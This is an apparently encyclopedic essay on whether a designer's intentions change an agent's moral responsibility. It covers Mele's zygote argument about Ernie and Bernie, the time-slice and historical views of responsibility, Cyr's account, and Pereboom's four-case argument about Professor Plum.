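# Whether a designer's intentions can change the responsibility of an otherwise identical agent

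## What is being asked, and about which two agents?

Moral responsibility here means deserving blame or praise for an act. It takes more than causing something, since a driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but doesn't deserve blame for it. Philosophers disagree about what else responsibility requires, and in particular about whether a person's origins matter. One such disagreement is about an agent whom someone designed, atom by atom, so that he would one day do a particular thing.

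The standard example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen thirty years from now. From the state of the universe and its laws, she works out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with one exact constitution, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who in thirty years will deliberate, judge it best to do A, and do it. His doing A will bring about the event, so she creates that zygote in Mary. It grows into Ernie, who deliberates and does A. Mele leaves A unspecified, but the puzzle is easier to feel if A is bad, so suppose that Ernie defrauds an elderly neighbour.

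Bernie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement calls him, is Ernie's double. His zygote has the same constitution as Ernie's, but his parents conceived him in the usual way, with no designer. He has the same childhood as Ernie, goes through the same deliberation and commits the same fraud. If Bernie deserves blame, does Ernie deserve as much? In their survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) expect many people to think that Ernie is not responsible. That reaction is understandable, since Diana had the idea of the fraud before he did. But every cell division, thought and hesitation in Ernie's life also occurs in Bernie's. If Ernie deserves less blame, it is because of something that happened before he could think.

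Mele described Ernie so that none of the usual excuses apply to him. Ernie is mentally healthy, well informed, a reliable reasoner and ideally self-controlled. Nobody coerced him into his attitudes, and if he has values that he could not give up, they play no part in his doing A. Kearns (2011) goes further in *Aborting the zygote argument*, stipulating that Ernie meets any other condition on free will that a defender of his responsibility might reasonably propose. Mele also extended Diana's plan to cover everything Ernie ever does, because otherwise someone could reply that she undermined his responsibility for only one act.

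### The zygote argument

Mele built the case to test a view about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. If determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world a million years ago already settled that Bernie would commit his fraud. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. They typically look to how the agent works, such as whether he can recognise and respond to reasons or whether he endorses the desires he acts on. Incompatibilists hold that no one can be responsible if determinism is true. Some of them, called libertarians, add that people do sometimes act freely, because determinism is false in the right places. Others doubt that anyone is responsible.

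The argument has three steps, which in paraphrase run:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how any normal human zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

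We can call step 1 the Ernie premise and step 2 the no-difference premise. The Ernie premise is a judgement about one case and rests mostly on intuition. Mele is agnostic about it, and so about the conclusion, as Fischer points out in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. The no-difference premise concerns the designer's role. Anyone who thinks a designer's intention can by itself change what an agent deserves has to reject this premise, and anyone who thinks it cannot has a strong reason to accept the premise.

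Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, objects that the argument's conclusion is stronger than its premises support. To say that determinism "precludes" responsibility is to say that determinism explains why nobody is responsible. The premises show at most that the two never occur together, and something else might explain that. Mickelson suggests the fact that nobody creates himself, which would be true under any laws. In later versions, Mele dropped the "because" clause from the Ernie premise and narrowed the conclusion, in one version to human beings who develop from normal zygotes. Neither the objection nor these revisions affect the question about Ernie and Bernie, because the later version that Mickelson reproduces still contains the no-difference premise as a claim about moral responsibility.

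The no-difference premise covers every ordinary zygote. The parity thesis is the narrower claim that Ernie and Bernie are equally responsible, whether fully, partly or not at all. If parity fails, the no-difference premise fails too, since Bernie's zygote is a normal one in a deterministic universe. If parity holds, establishing the premise still takes a further step from Bernie to everybody else, whose cells and lives are not copies of Ernie's. That step looks small, though, because the only special thing about Bernie is his resemblance to Ernie, who belongs to a separate story.

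Parity is neutral about determinism. Mele makes the same point about the no-difference premise in a passage that Mickelson quotes: on its own, the premise is consistent with Ernie's acting freely whether or not Diana created him. An incompatibilist can easily accept parity, because if determinism by itself removes all responsibility, neither Ernie nor Bernie has any for Diana to take away. The question therefore matters only if Bernie is responsible to some degree. If he is, is Ernie responsible to the same degree?

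The question also concerns a specific kind of responsibility, the kind that involves desert, where a wrongdoer deserves blame just because he did wrong. The incompatibilist Derk Pereboom, whose manipulation cases are the other main reference point in this literature, separates this kind from looser ones. It might be right to object to someone's conduct, or to demand that he change, even if he deserves no blame. Pereboom grants that the looser kinds are compatible with determinism. A defender of Ernie's innocence could likewise agree that the neighbour should confront Ernie and ask for the money back. The dispute is about whether Ernie deserves less blame than Bernie.

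### What is the same and what is different

Ernie and Bernie are intrinsic duplicates, which means they have all the same internal properties, though their relations to other things may differ. They have the same cells, and the same beliefs and moods in the same order. Mele's comparison also matches their surroundings. He imagines two deterministic universes, one where Diana makes the zygote and one where it comes about normally in Mary at the same moment, and supposes that the man's life is the same in both "down to the smallest detail". There have to be two universes because two zygotes, or the men they become, cannot occupy the same place at the same time.

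Two deterministic universes can have different pasts and later match. Determinism, as defined above, requires only that the same past and laws give the same future, so different pasts may still converge, as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both come to 8. If the laws also make each state of the universe fix its own history, the two universes must keep differing somewhere, but the difference can be far from Ernie. For example, Diana may well go on existing in her universe, so long as she leaves him alone.

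The remaining difference is that Ernie's universe has a designer. She foresaw the act, and she gave the zygote its constitution because she wanted the event. If she had wanted something else, she would have built a different zygote, which would presumably have grown into a different person who did something different. None of this is true of Bernie, whose later conduct played no part in anyone's reasons for making him.

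Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, adds a difference between the two cases. A zygote does not determine a life alone. In another town or century, the same zygote would have become a man with other habits and perhaps no elderly neighbour. Diana therefore had to build a zygote to suit the circumstances of the next thirty years. No one did this in Bernie's universe, although the zygote and the circumstances fit together in just the same way.

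These differences usually occur together, but they need not. Kearns describes a Diana who assembles Ernie's zygote without predicting or planning anything he will do. He describes another who has a plan but miscalculates, so that Ernie lives a life quite unlike the one she intended. Anyone who holds that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie because of Diana needs to explain whether the relevant feature is her existence, her wanting the act, her knowing about it, or her success.

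Mele calls Diana's creation of Ernie original design rather than manipulation, because he thinks one can only manipulate a person who already exists, and Ernie did not exist when Diana set to work. Kearns thinks a person can be manipulated in advance and that the choice of word makes no substantive difference. For the zygote argument, he is probably right about the word, but the timing matters for another reason. If a team of psychologists replaced a gentle adult's values overnight, she would differ internally from someone who developed the same values over years, and one could attribute the difference in responsibility to that. There is no such internal difference between Ernie and a counterpart whom nobody designed.

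### What responsibility might depend on

One kind of fact supervenes on another when the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. For example, a bank account's balance supervenes on its transactions, including fees and interest, because two accounts with the same transactions must have the same balance. Very different transactions can also produce the same balance. Whether a designer's intention can change an agent's responsibility depends on what responsibility supervenes on, and three answers are under consideration.

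On the time-slice view, an agent's responsibility depends only on his psychology when he acts, however he came to have it. Mele (2019), in *Instant Agents, Minutelings, and Radical Reversals*, uses "internal condition" for roughly everything psychological that is true of an agent at a time. Harry Frankfurt, the view's best-known defender, says outright that it makes no difference whether natural forces or another person's designs shaped the agent. The view needs one qualification to be plausible. A man who drinks until he no longer knows that he is unfit to drive, and then kills a pedestrian, may be to blame for the death because he was to blame for the drinking. His past matters here, but only because one responsibility derives from the other. The dispute, as De Marco and Cyr note, is about direct responsibility, which does not derive from responsibility for anything else.

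On the life-history view, an agent's responsibility depends on how his psychology developed as well as on what it is like when he acts. Being a scar depends on history in the same way, since a patch of skin is a scar only if it healed from a wound, and a perfect copy that formed some other way is not one. Mele's own proposal for compatibilists is a view of this kind. It denies responsibility to an agent who acts on values that he cannot shed and that he acquired in a way that bypassed his capacity to assess and control them. The proposal therefore denies responsibility to the psychologists' victim. It does not deny it to Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

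On the manipulator-focused view, an agent's responsibility also depends on relations to other agents. The label comes from *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024), which uses it for views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects freedom and responsibility. A forged banknote is similar. It can match a genuine note in every fibre and pass through the same wallets afterwards, but it is still a forgery because of who printed it.

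The three bases are nested, since psychology at the time of acting is part of internal history, which is part of internal history plus relations to others. Ernie and Bernie match in their psychology when they act and in their internal history, so the time-slice view and the life-history view both imply parity, even though their defenders disagree sharply about the psychologists' victim. Only someone who brings in relations to other agents can deny parity, and even they need not. They could hold that some relations to others matter (a threat at gunpoint, perhaps) but that having had a designer does not.

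The literature's terms make this easy to miss. "Internalism" and "structuralism" usually mean the time-slice view, and "externalism" means whatever opposes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement equates externalist theories with historical theories, and its examples of historical properties are being a sunburn and being a genuine dollar bill. But two burns could have the same history inside the skin, one from the sun and one from a lamp, and only the first would be a sunburn. The examples therefore fit relations to something outside at least as well as they fit a developmental history. So "externalism" covers both the life-history view and the manipulator-focused view, even though the two can give different answers about Ernie. Mele calls himself an externalist about responsibility and also says that he sees "no way around" the no-difference premise. These positions are consistent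 because his externalism is the life-history kind, and it is the manipulator-focused kind that would separate Ernie from Bernie.

### The possible verdicts

Three verdicts on the two men are worth keeping apart.

| Verdict | Parity thesis | Effect on the zygote argument | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are responsible, to the same degree | True | The Ernie premise is false | Fischer |
| Neither is responsible | True | Both premises stand | Pereboom |
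| Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible while Bernie is | False | The no-difference premise is false | Schlosser |

Ernie and Bernie can be responsible to the same degree even if that degree is reduced. Patrick Todd has argued that a critic of compatibilism needs to show only that Ernie deserves less blame than he otherwise would, not that he is wholly blameless, provided the reduction carries over to everyone in a deterministic universe. Some compatibilists reply that they can accept determinism reducing responsibility, as long as it does not abolish it. On this view, Ernie and Bernie are both somewhat responsible, and to the same degree.

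Compatibilists have two standard replies to the argument, which Michael McKenna labelled hard-line and soft-line. The hard-line reply is that the designed agent is responsible. Mele recommends that compatibilists say this about Ernie, and Fischer does. Fischer argues that, given independent reasons for compatibilism, the intentions of whoever made the zygote are irrelevant to what the grown man deserves thirty years later. The soft-line reply is that the designed agent is not responsible, or is less responsible, but that something distinguishes him from ordinary agents in a deterministic universe.

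"Soft-line" and "hard-line" describe replies to individual cases, so the same philosopher may take a soft line on the psychologists' victim and a hard line on Ernie. Anyone whose only historical condition is the absence of bypassing more or less has to reply this way. The standing worry about soft-line replies, as De Marco and Cyr explain, is that whenever a compatibilist names a condition that the manipulated agent fails, an opponent can construct a new agent who meets it. Ernie is such an agent when the condition is the absence of bypassing.

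Some replies fit both labels. Someone who says that Ernie is responsible for the fraud, but less so than Bernie, rejects the Ernie premise, as hard-liners do, and the no-difference premise, as soft-liners do. If the question is whether Ernie and Bernie are equally responsible, rejecting the no-difference premise is what matters, so this is a soft-line reply.

Kearns gives neither reply. He argues that if designed agents lack freedom, any reason an incompatibilist has to extend that verdict to ordinary people already assumes incompatibilism. A compatibilist can therefore leave open whether Ernie is free. That may well be enough to defend compatibilism, but it does not settle whether Ernie deserves the same blame as Bernie.

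## Does responsibility depend only on what goes on inside the agent?

Ernie and Bernie deserve the same blame on both the time-slice view and the life-history view. The two views differ on people whose values someone else has replaced. Many philosophers think the time-slice view is wrong about such people, and have concluded that an agent's past matters too.

### Frankfurt's and Watson's reasons

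Frankfurt distinguishes having a desire from identifying with it. Two men might both want to humiliate a colleague, but one is ashamed of the desire and the other is wholeheartedly behind it. In passages Cyr quotes in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, Frankfurt concludes that someone who does a thing because he wants to, and has no reservations about wanting to, is responsible for it however he came to be like that. Frankfurt's only other condition is that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's attitudes, since otherwise it would not really be his.

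He accepts that this applies to manipulation too. If a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she then does because of it. He reasons that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway. Compatibilists already accept that a man can be responsible even if natural causes settled his character before his birth. On this view, it should make no difference if those causes included somebody's plans.

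As it stands, this reason is too weak. Mele (2016) points out that circumstances beyond our control can shape us without being the only thing that does. A recovering alcoholic, for example, may have some control over whether he will be within reach of a glass of whiskey in a few minutes. Some people, but not others, have also helped shape their own characters. Frankfurt thinks this difference never affects responsibility for a particular act, but the remark about circumstances doesn't show that.

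Gary Watson, the other standard defender of the time-slice view, has a tighter argument. Let C be any set of conditions that a compatibilist regards as enough for free and responsible agency. Compatibilists think responsibility can exist under determinism, so people in some deterministic world could meet C. A sufficiently powerful being could create such a world on purpose by arranging its early conditions. The people in it would meet C, so they would be free and responsible even though someone had designed them. Watson adds that if a robot is a creature whose existence and detailed program someone designed, compatibilists must allow that a free agent could be a robot.

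Mele accepts the main point of this argument but denies that the time-slice view follows from it, because C might include a condition about the past. Suppose C requires that a person has worked out her values for herself over a number of years. The powerful being can create a world where people do that, and they will be both designed and responsible, although the time-slice view is false. Mele compares the claim that all human beings are adult males. That claim implies that the only human being in his office is an adult male, which was true when he was writing, but this is no evidence for the general claim.

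Watson's argument has another gap, which bears directly on Ernie. It works only if C has no clause about designers. If a compatibilist adds a clause to C requiring that nobody set the agent up to perform the act, then no being, however powerful, can set someone up to perform an act and have him meet C when he performs it. Most compatibilists don't include such a clause, and perhaps they are right not to. But Watson's argument can't justify leaving it out, because the argument assumes that it has been left out.

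### Chuck and Sweet Sally

Mele tests the time-slice view with two agents who are alike when they act but became that way differently. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he tortured animals and sometimes felt guilty or squeamish about it. He thought conventional morality was a system for weaklings, so he set out to harden himself, partly by being cruel more often, until he had no mercy left. He did this freely and was responsible for it. He then kills a homeless man called Don.

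Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases the values that would compete with Chuck's and implants his, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, although she never liked him. She thinks it over, finds that it fits everything she now values, and kills him that afternoon. In an earlier version, Mele calls her Beth. Beth had been rather selfish and cruel as a teenager and had worked hard to change, and the psychologists restore her old values on the night of the killing.

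Sally meets Frankfurt's conditions as fully as Chuck does, so on his view she is as responsible for killing George as Chuck is for killing Don. Mele says he cannot help seeing her as not responsible at all, and many readers agree. In his reversed version of the story, manipulators give Chuck the kind woman's values for a day, and he spends it working on a house-building charity's site and buying about fifty boxes of Girl Scout cookies for a homeless shelter. His motives are pure, but Mele thinks he deserves no moral credit. The reversed story makes it less likely that we excuse Sally only out of sympathy for a nice person.

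Mele's verdicts do not depend on Sally being unable to do otherwise because her new values leave no room for mercy. They stay the same in a version where Chuck has not quite finished hardening himself, so he can still show mercy, at least in a sense that compatibilists accept, and Sally receives a copy of his values with the same ability. Richard Double worried that if compatibilists let Sally's history excuse her, they may have to let determinism excuse everyone. In reply, Mele adds a tiny chance that the implanted values fall short, and another that Sally has a breakdown instead of acting on them. Neither happens. Sally still seems innocent, although nothing determined her to kill George, so a compatibilist can excuse her without appealing to determinism.

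Some defenders of the time-slice view accept the verdict that Mele rejects. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* quotes Manuel Vargas, who says that a woman manipulated into one day of evil really is responsible for what she does that day, because she acts with ill will. David Brink describes a woman called Fig who has paranoid delusions about Professor Plum but is too incompetent to act on them. Manipulation makes her able to respond to reasons, and she then kills Plum. Brink thinks she has no more excuse than someone who was always sane.

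Brink's verdict is plausible, but Fig's case differs from Sally's in an important way. The manipulators gave Fig an ability she had lacked, whereas the psychologists destroyed the character Sally had built. Fig's case is a good counterexample to the claim that manipulation always excuses, but few of Frankfurt's opponents need to make that claim.

Michael McKenna has suggested a gentler defence, which De Marco and Cyr describe in their survey. Sally is just as responsible for her killing as Chuck is for his, but Chuck is responsible for more things, since he is also to blame for becoming a killer. This probably explains part of the contrast, but not why some readers still want to excuse Sally when asked only about the killing of George. Defenders of the time-slice view can reject this intuition as evidence, but they then need a good independent argument, and neither Frankfurt's remark nor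 Watson's argument is one.

### What bypassing accounts can and cannot explain

Mele, Fischer, McKenna, and Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers have all offered accounts that excuse Sally by appeal to bypassing. A normal adult can assess her values critically, endorse them or give them up, and sustain the ones she keeps. The psychologists bypassed these capacities when they gave Sally her new values, while Chuck used his own to become what he is. A freak electrical storm that did the same to Sally's brain would excuse her just as well, so the explanation doesn't require a manipulator.

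Bypassing can't always excuse, because ordinary life is full of it. De Marco and Cyr use a case of Mele's about Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. A manipulator gives him about one extra urge a day, which he can always resist, and he gives in about one time in twenty. It would be odd to say that Carl is responsible when he gives in to a natural urge but not when he gives in to one of these. Bypassing accounts therefore need more detail, and Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates his own. An agent is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

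1. For years, until manipulators reached him, his values ruled out even a desire to do that kind of thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the act attracted him.
4. As a result, either he could not bring himself to do anything else, or he could do so only because of implanted values quite unlike the ones he lost.

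Sally satisfies all four. Ernie's case is different because nobody turned him into a fraudster after years of settled honesty.

Diana also didn't bypass any of Ernie's capacities, since a zygote has none. He develops them in the normal way as he grows up, and then uses them. He learns from what happens when he lies to his teachers, and he keeps some values and drops others.

The reply that Diana bypassed Ernie's capacities in advance, by settling where they would lead him, applies equally to Bernie. The past and the laws of nature settled Bernie's values just as firmly, and he had no more say than Ernie did about his zygote, his surroundings or those laws. If settling the outcome in advance counts as bypassing, it happens to everyone in a deterministic universe, so a compatibilist cannot treat it as an excuse.

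Rewording the condition won't solve the problem. An improved version might mention years of reflection, the order in which the agent acquired his values, or how much he contributed to them at each stage. Any of these could distinguish Sally from Chuck, who reached the same values by very different routes. But Ernie and Bernie have the same inner life throughout, so they would meet each of these conditions to the same degree.

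A condition that separated the two men would have to mention Diana, which would make it manipulator-focused. De Marco and Cyr suspect that this limit on bypassing accounts is one reason most recent attempts to explain our reactions to manipulated agents are manipulator-focused.

### Why changing an adult is different from designing a zygote

Mele distinguishes Sally's radical reversal from Ernie's original design, which explains why he can excuse Sally and still advise compatibilists to say that Ernie is responsible. Chuck had a say in acquiring his murderous values and Sally had none, so a compatibilist can appeal to that difference. Ernie and Bernie don't differ in this way, because they had equally little say about their zygotes.

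The two kinds of case also threaten different theories. Ernie's case threatens compatibilism, through the zygote argument. Hardly anyone wakes up with a stranger's values, as Sally does, so excusing her counts against the time-slice view but not against compatibilism.

Mele concludes that anyone who moves from equal verdicts on Ernie and Bernie to equal verdicts on Sally and Chuck needs an argument for that step. This seems right, and the reverse step needs one too. If Sally is excused because she lost overnight the values she had made her own, Ernie needs a different excuse, because he has suffered no such loss. Excusing Sally would then not support excusing Ernie, even if a reader feels the same about both.

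### Cyr's argument that a past is not required

Cyr thinks compatibilists have to accept a version of the time-slice view after all. His argument depends on the difference between whether someone is responsible and how responsible he is. A child of four or five may deserve a little blame for something he does, but much less than an adult would, because he understands less and has less control. Mele's pair of cases might therefore show only that Sally is less responsible than Chuck, not that she isn't responsible at all.

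The argument also relies on the idea of constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person one is. Someone who had no control over the character she acts from is entirely lucky in this sense. Cyr's *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck* contains an earlier version of the argument, which in paraphrase runs:

1. Agents who are entirely lucky in their characters can be responsible for what they do.
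2. There is no relevant difference between those agents and agents like Sally.
3. So agents like Sally can be responsible for what they do.

If this is correct, no historical condition that Sally fails can be necessary for responsibility. The first premise is hard for a compatibilist to deny. Anyone who is responsible for something, and who has not always existed, must have performed a first act for which she was responsible. She could not already have been responsible for the character it came from. Mele agrees that if children ever become responsible, an agent need not first be responsible for some part of his own psychology.

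The second premise is weaker. Cyr supports it by arguing that Sally and the child both act from values they had no control over, and that both can be sane, rational and aware of the moral significance of what they do. Mele replies in *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020) that even before a normal child is responsible for anything, he learns from the results of what he does and adjusts his behaviour. That gives him some control over his values, although not enough for moral responsibility, while Sally had no control over hers.

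Cyr answers that control of this lesser kind can't affect who is responsible. He imagines Tony, an ordinary boy about to perform his first responsible act, and Anton, who is just like Tony except that manipulators have just given him Tony's values. Neither is responsible for having the values, and Cyr finds it intuitive that both are slightly responsible for the act. Mele's 2025 paper gives a case that supports the opposite view. Manipulators give Mickey, a very nice little boy who is also on the threshold of responsibility, a little rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, because he had made a modest contribution to his old values, the new ones are very different, and he probably wouldn't have done anything nasty without the manipulation.

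The cases of small children probably can't settle this, since philosophers on both sides report the intuitions that suit them. A more direct objection to the second premise is that the psychologists wiped out a character that was largely Sally's own work, while a child who is just becoming responsible has lost nothing comparable. Mele's four conditions make this loss part of Sally's excuse, but Cyr compares the two only on whether they controlled the values they have now. He may be right that the loss is irrelevant, but he needs an argument for it. Until he has one, he has shown only that compatibilists can hold Sally slightly responsible, not that they must.

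The outcome of this dispute makes no difference to Ernie's case. Cyr gives a version of Chuck's story in which a goddess creates Chuck in a deterministic world, intending him to harden his heart and eventually kill George, and he does both. Cyr holds this Chuck much more responsible than Sally, because Chuck still helped shape his own character. Mele also thinks this Chuck is responsible if compatibilism is true. Cyr says that original design does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary determinism.

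Luck, in Cyr's sense, is the absence of control by the agent himself. Ernie is therefore as much a product of luck as Bernie, because he had exactly as much control, even though Diana meant him to turn out as he did.

### History as a matter of degree

*Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* develops Cyr's position into what he calls history-sensitive structuralism. On this view, an agent's psychology when he acts is enough to make him responsible, but his past affects how responsible he is. Above a minimum, his responsibility increases with his control, and luck in his character reduces his control. He can gradually reduce that luck by making choices that shape his character. So Cyr agrees with the time-slice view about whether Sally is responsible at all, and with the life-history view about how much blame she deserves. The parity thesis is about equal responsibility, so his view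 on how much blame she deserves is the relevant part.

Cyr's main example in the later paper is another, much milder story of Mele's. A dean wants one of his philosophers to work as hard as her tireless colleague, so he has her brainwashed into valuing philosophy above everything else. That evening she stays late to review a manuscript. Cyr thinks she deserves some credit for it, but less than her colleague would. It is easy to accept this about a manuscript, but harder to accept the parallel claim that Sally deserves a small amount of blame for a murder, perhaps as much as a young child would for a first misdeed.

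Cyr offers two further arguments against Mele, one of them about recovery. Mele agrees that a manipulated person can become responsible again, and describes the brainwashed philosopher a year later, when she has reflected on her new values and embraced them. Cyr objects that Mele doesn't fully explain when or how this happens. On Cyr's own view, she never entirely lost responsibility and regains the rest by the usual process. But if Sally is excused because her new values bypassed her capacities, a natural answer is that she recovers responsibility as she uses those capacities to assess the values. This answer leaves the timing vague, but so does Cyr's account of how children become responsible.

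The other argument returns to Carl and his snacks. A weak subliminal urge leaves Carl responsible, but on Mele's view a complete overnight replacement of his values would not. A series of cases connects these two, each with slightly stronger influence, so Mele seems to need a point at which Carl suddenly goes from fully responsible to not responsible at all. Cyr can say that responsibility declines gradually, which is an advantage over an all-or-nothing account of bypassing. But Cyr concedes that Mele could perhaps add degrees to his account, which would remove most of the advantage.

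The more basic question is why luck in one's character should reduce control over one's acts. In Mele's modified story, Sally is as able to show mercy as Chuck is. A defender of the time-slice view can say that she has equal control over the killing and less control over being a killer, which is McKenna's point about being responsible for fewer things. Cyr replies that this misunderstands constitutive luck. He holds that luck and control vary inversely, so Sally's bad luck in her values reduces her control over the killing itself, but his opponent would dispute that claim. McKenna has also suggested to Cyr that responsibility might instead depend on the quality of an agent's will, in which case two people who act with the same ill will are equally to blame. The best reason for Cyr's view is that it fits the common reaction that Sally can't deserve what Chuck deserves.

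### Agents with no past at all

If an agent's history matters to its responsibility, can an agent without a history be responsible? David Zimmerman coined the term "instant agents" for beings who come into existence fully formed. Mele's example is Athena, who appears by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and with the ability to shed any of the values. He also describes "minutelings". People grow a cloned human body for years without letting it become conscious, then give it the complete psychology of a normal adult, including false memories that match the adult's real ones. It can live for no more than a minute. Mele imagines that, during that minute, the minuteling and the original adult are in exactly similar situations where each must make a morally significant decision.

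On the time-slice view, the two agents are equally responsible for what they decide. On a life-history view, the answer depends on whether the historical condition is positive or negative. A positive condition requires a certain kind of past, so no agent could be responsible for its first act. A negative condition only rules out certain kinds of past, such as one containing a radical reversal. An instant agent has no past, so it meets any negative condition.

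Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive condition. A responsible agent must have come to see himself as someone whose choices affect the world and who is a fair target for praise and blame, and he must have formed these beliefs from appropriate evidence. Mele tests the evidence requirement with the case of Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, without drawing on any of his experience. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Most people would probably agree. The case is good evidence against the idea that this particular belief needs the right origin, but Phil's kindness is still his own, so the case shows little about agents whose whole character has no origin in their lives.

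Mele himself proposes only a negative condition. He is agnostic about whether instant agents are responsible for anything. He is not even sure that Athena is possible, because on Donald Davidson's theory of the mind a being that came into existence that way would have no thoughts. This worry doesn't apply to Ernie, who has had thirty years of ordinary dealings with the world, matching Bernie's. Mele suggests that instant agents are hard to judge because the stories combine something like a child's first responsible act, which is usually trivial, with something like an adult's murder. He also tentatively proposes that an agent who is not responsible for any part of the psychology he acts from lacks "full-blown" responsibility for the act. That is close to Cyr's view, and the two disagree mostly about whether Sally deserves a little blame or none.

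Instant agents might help with that disagreement. Suppose one appears with Chuck's values and kills someone. Like Sally, it had no control over its values, but it has not lost any values of its own. If it deserves as much blame as Chuck, then lack of control over one's values does not even reduce responsibility, and Sally's excuse must be that the psychologists destroyed her old values. If it deserves only a little blame, Cyr's explanation looks better. Unfortunately, Mele finds that he has no intuition either way about these cases.

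This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between designed and undesigned agents. Suppose a goddess makes an instant agent because she wants a fraud committed, and lightning produces its exact double. Each commits the fraud in its first minute. They have the same psychology and no past, so they are equally responsible on the time-slice view and on every version of the life-history view.

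## Why think the designer's intention makes no difference?

The time-slice and life-history views both imply that Ernie and Bernie deserve equal blame, but only because neither view counts anything outside the agent. Someone who suspects that Diana matters won't accept that assumption. The claim that they are equally to blame therefore needs other support, and much of it comes from thought experiments that remove a manipulator to see whether the verdict on his victim changes.

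### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Pereboom's four-case argument is the best known of these stories. He uses it to argue that determinism rules out responsibility, and one step in the argument is the claim that manipulators are irrelevant. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage and succeeds. He meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, because selfish reasons usually weigh heavily with him. His desire to kill isn't irresistible, and he wants to act on it, as Frankfurt requires. He responds to reasons, since he would have refrained if he had expected much worse consequences for himself. He can also grasp moral reasons, and usually follows them when the selfish reasons are weak.

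The cases differ only in what led to the decision. Gregg Caruso quotes the 2014 versions in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. In paraphrase, they run:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like device. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
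2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time. They intended this to lead him, in his present circumstances, to kill White.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason in the same way, and finished before he was able to resist. His character and circumstances now determine that he kills her.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision.

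Pereboom finds it intuitive that Plum isn't responsible in the button case. He then challenges compatibilists to find a relevant difference between each case and the next. He thinks it can't matter whether the neuroscientists acted a few seconds before the decision or forty years before, so the programmed Plum isn't responsible either. Training does much the same as programming, so it doesn't make Plum responsible. If there is no relevant difference between training and ordinary determinism, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

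The programming case is most like Ernie's. Like Diana, the neuroscientists intended a particular act and finished their work before the agent became an adult. The ordinary Plum is in Bernie's position, although, unlike Ernie and Bernie, he and the programmed Plum don't have the same life throughout.

### Replacing the neuroscientists with a machine

An obvious objection is that other people brought about Plum's decision in the first three cases but not in the fourth. The philosopher William Lycan suggested that in such stories we object to the victim being somebody's puppet. Pereboom replies with a machine that came into existence by chance and has no designer. It produces in Plum exactly the states that the neuroscientists produced, and Pereboom thinks that Plum is still not responsible. A compatibilist could say that manipulation by people or machines excuses the person manipulated, but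 Pereboom calls this "patently ad hoc", because its only attraction is that it gives the compatibilist the result he wants. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) treats the machine as a fifth case, which commentators have overlooked and on which the whole argument depends.

Pereboom can treat the neuroscientists as irrelevant to Plum's responsibility and still have a reason to include them. Matheson says that they clearly help to produce the intuition that Plum is innocent. He also discusses an objection by King, who concludes that we can learn nothing about people whom nobody manipulated from an intuition produced by manipulation. Pereboom's own explanation, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, is that most people assume that wrongdoers deserve blame and don't face up to what determinism implies. He hopes that a story about manipulation will make them see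 it, and he then argues that Plum is still innocent when we subtract the manipulation. On this account, the neuroscientists reveal Plum's innocence without causing it, as the dye injected for a scan reveals a blocked artery without causing the blockage.

The machine is a sensible way to choose between these explanations, because its influence is as vivid as the neuroscientists' and no one intends it. But the result depends on which case we put the machine in.

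Suppose a stray signal makes Plum more egoistic moments before he decides. Many people will excuse him, but perhaps because the signal interfered with his thinking. Nothing like that happens to Ernie or the ordinary Plum. Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, is sometimes inclined to distinguish the cases this way. Plum in the button case arguably acts from a process of reasoning that isn't his own, while the programmed Plum uses his own reasoning and the dispositions he started with, as everybody must. Demetriou (2010), who also publishes as Mickelson, argues in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* that an earlier version of the button case can be read in several ways. On some readings, a compatibilist can say that Plum is responsible. On the others, he isn't an agent when he kills White, so something other than determinism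 may explain why he seems innocent.

Partly in response, Pereboom has made the interference much milder. In his 2001 version, the neuroscientists produced Plum's every state from moment to moment, whereas now they only press a button once. Pereboom compares the effect to that of a bad smell, which can make us judge someone more harshly without making our reasoning any less our own. In his example, the neuroscientists calculate that fifteen "egoistic strength units" will guarantee the murder, and they supply exactly fifteen. Plum's urge is still resistible, because if he had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, the murder would have required sixteen units and he would not have killed White.

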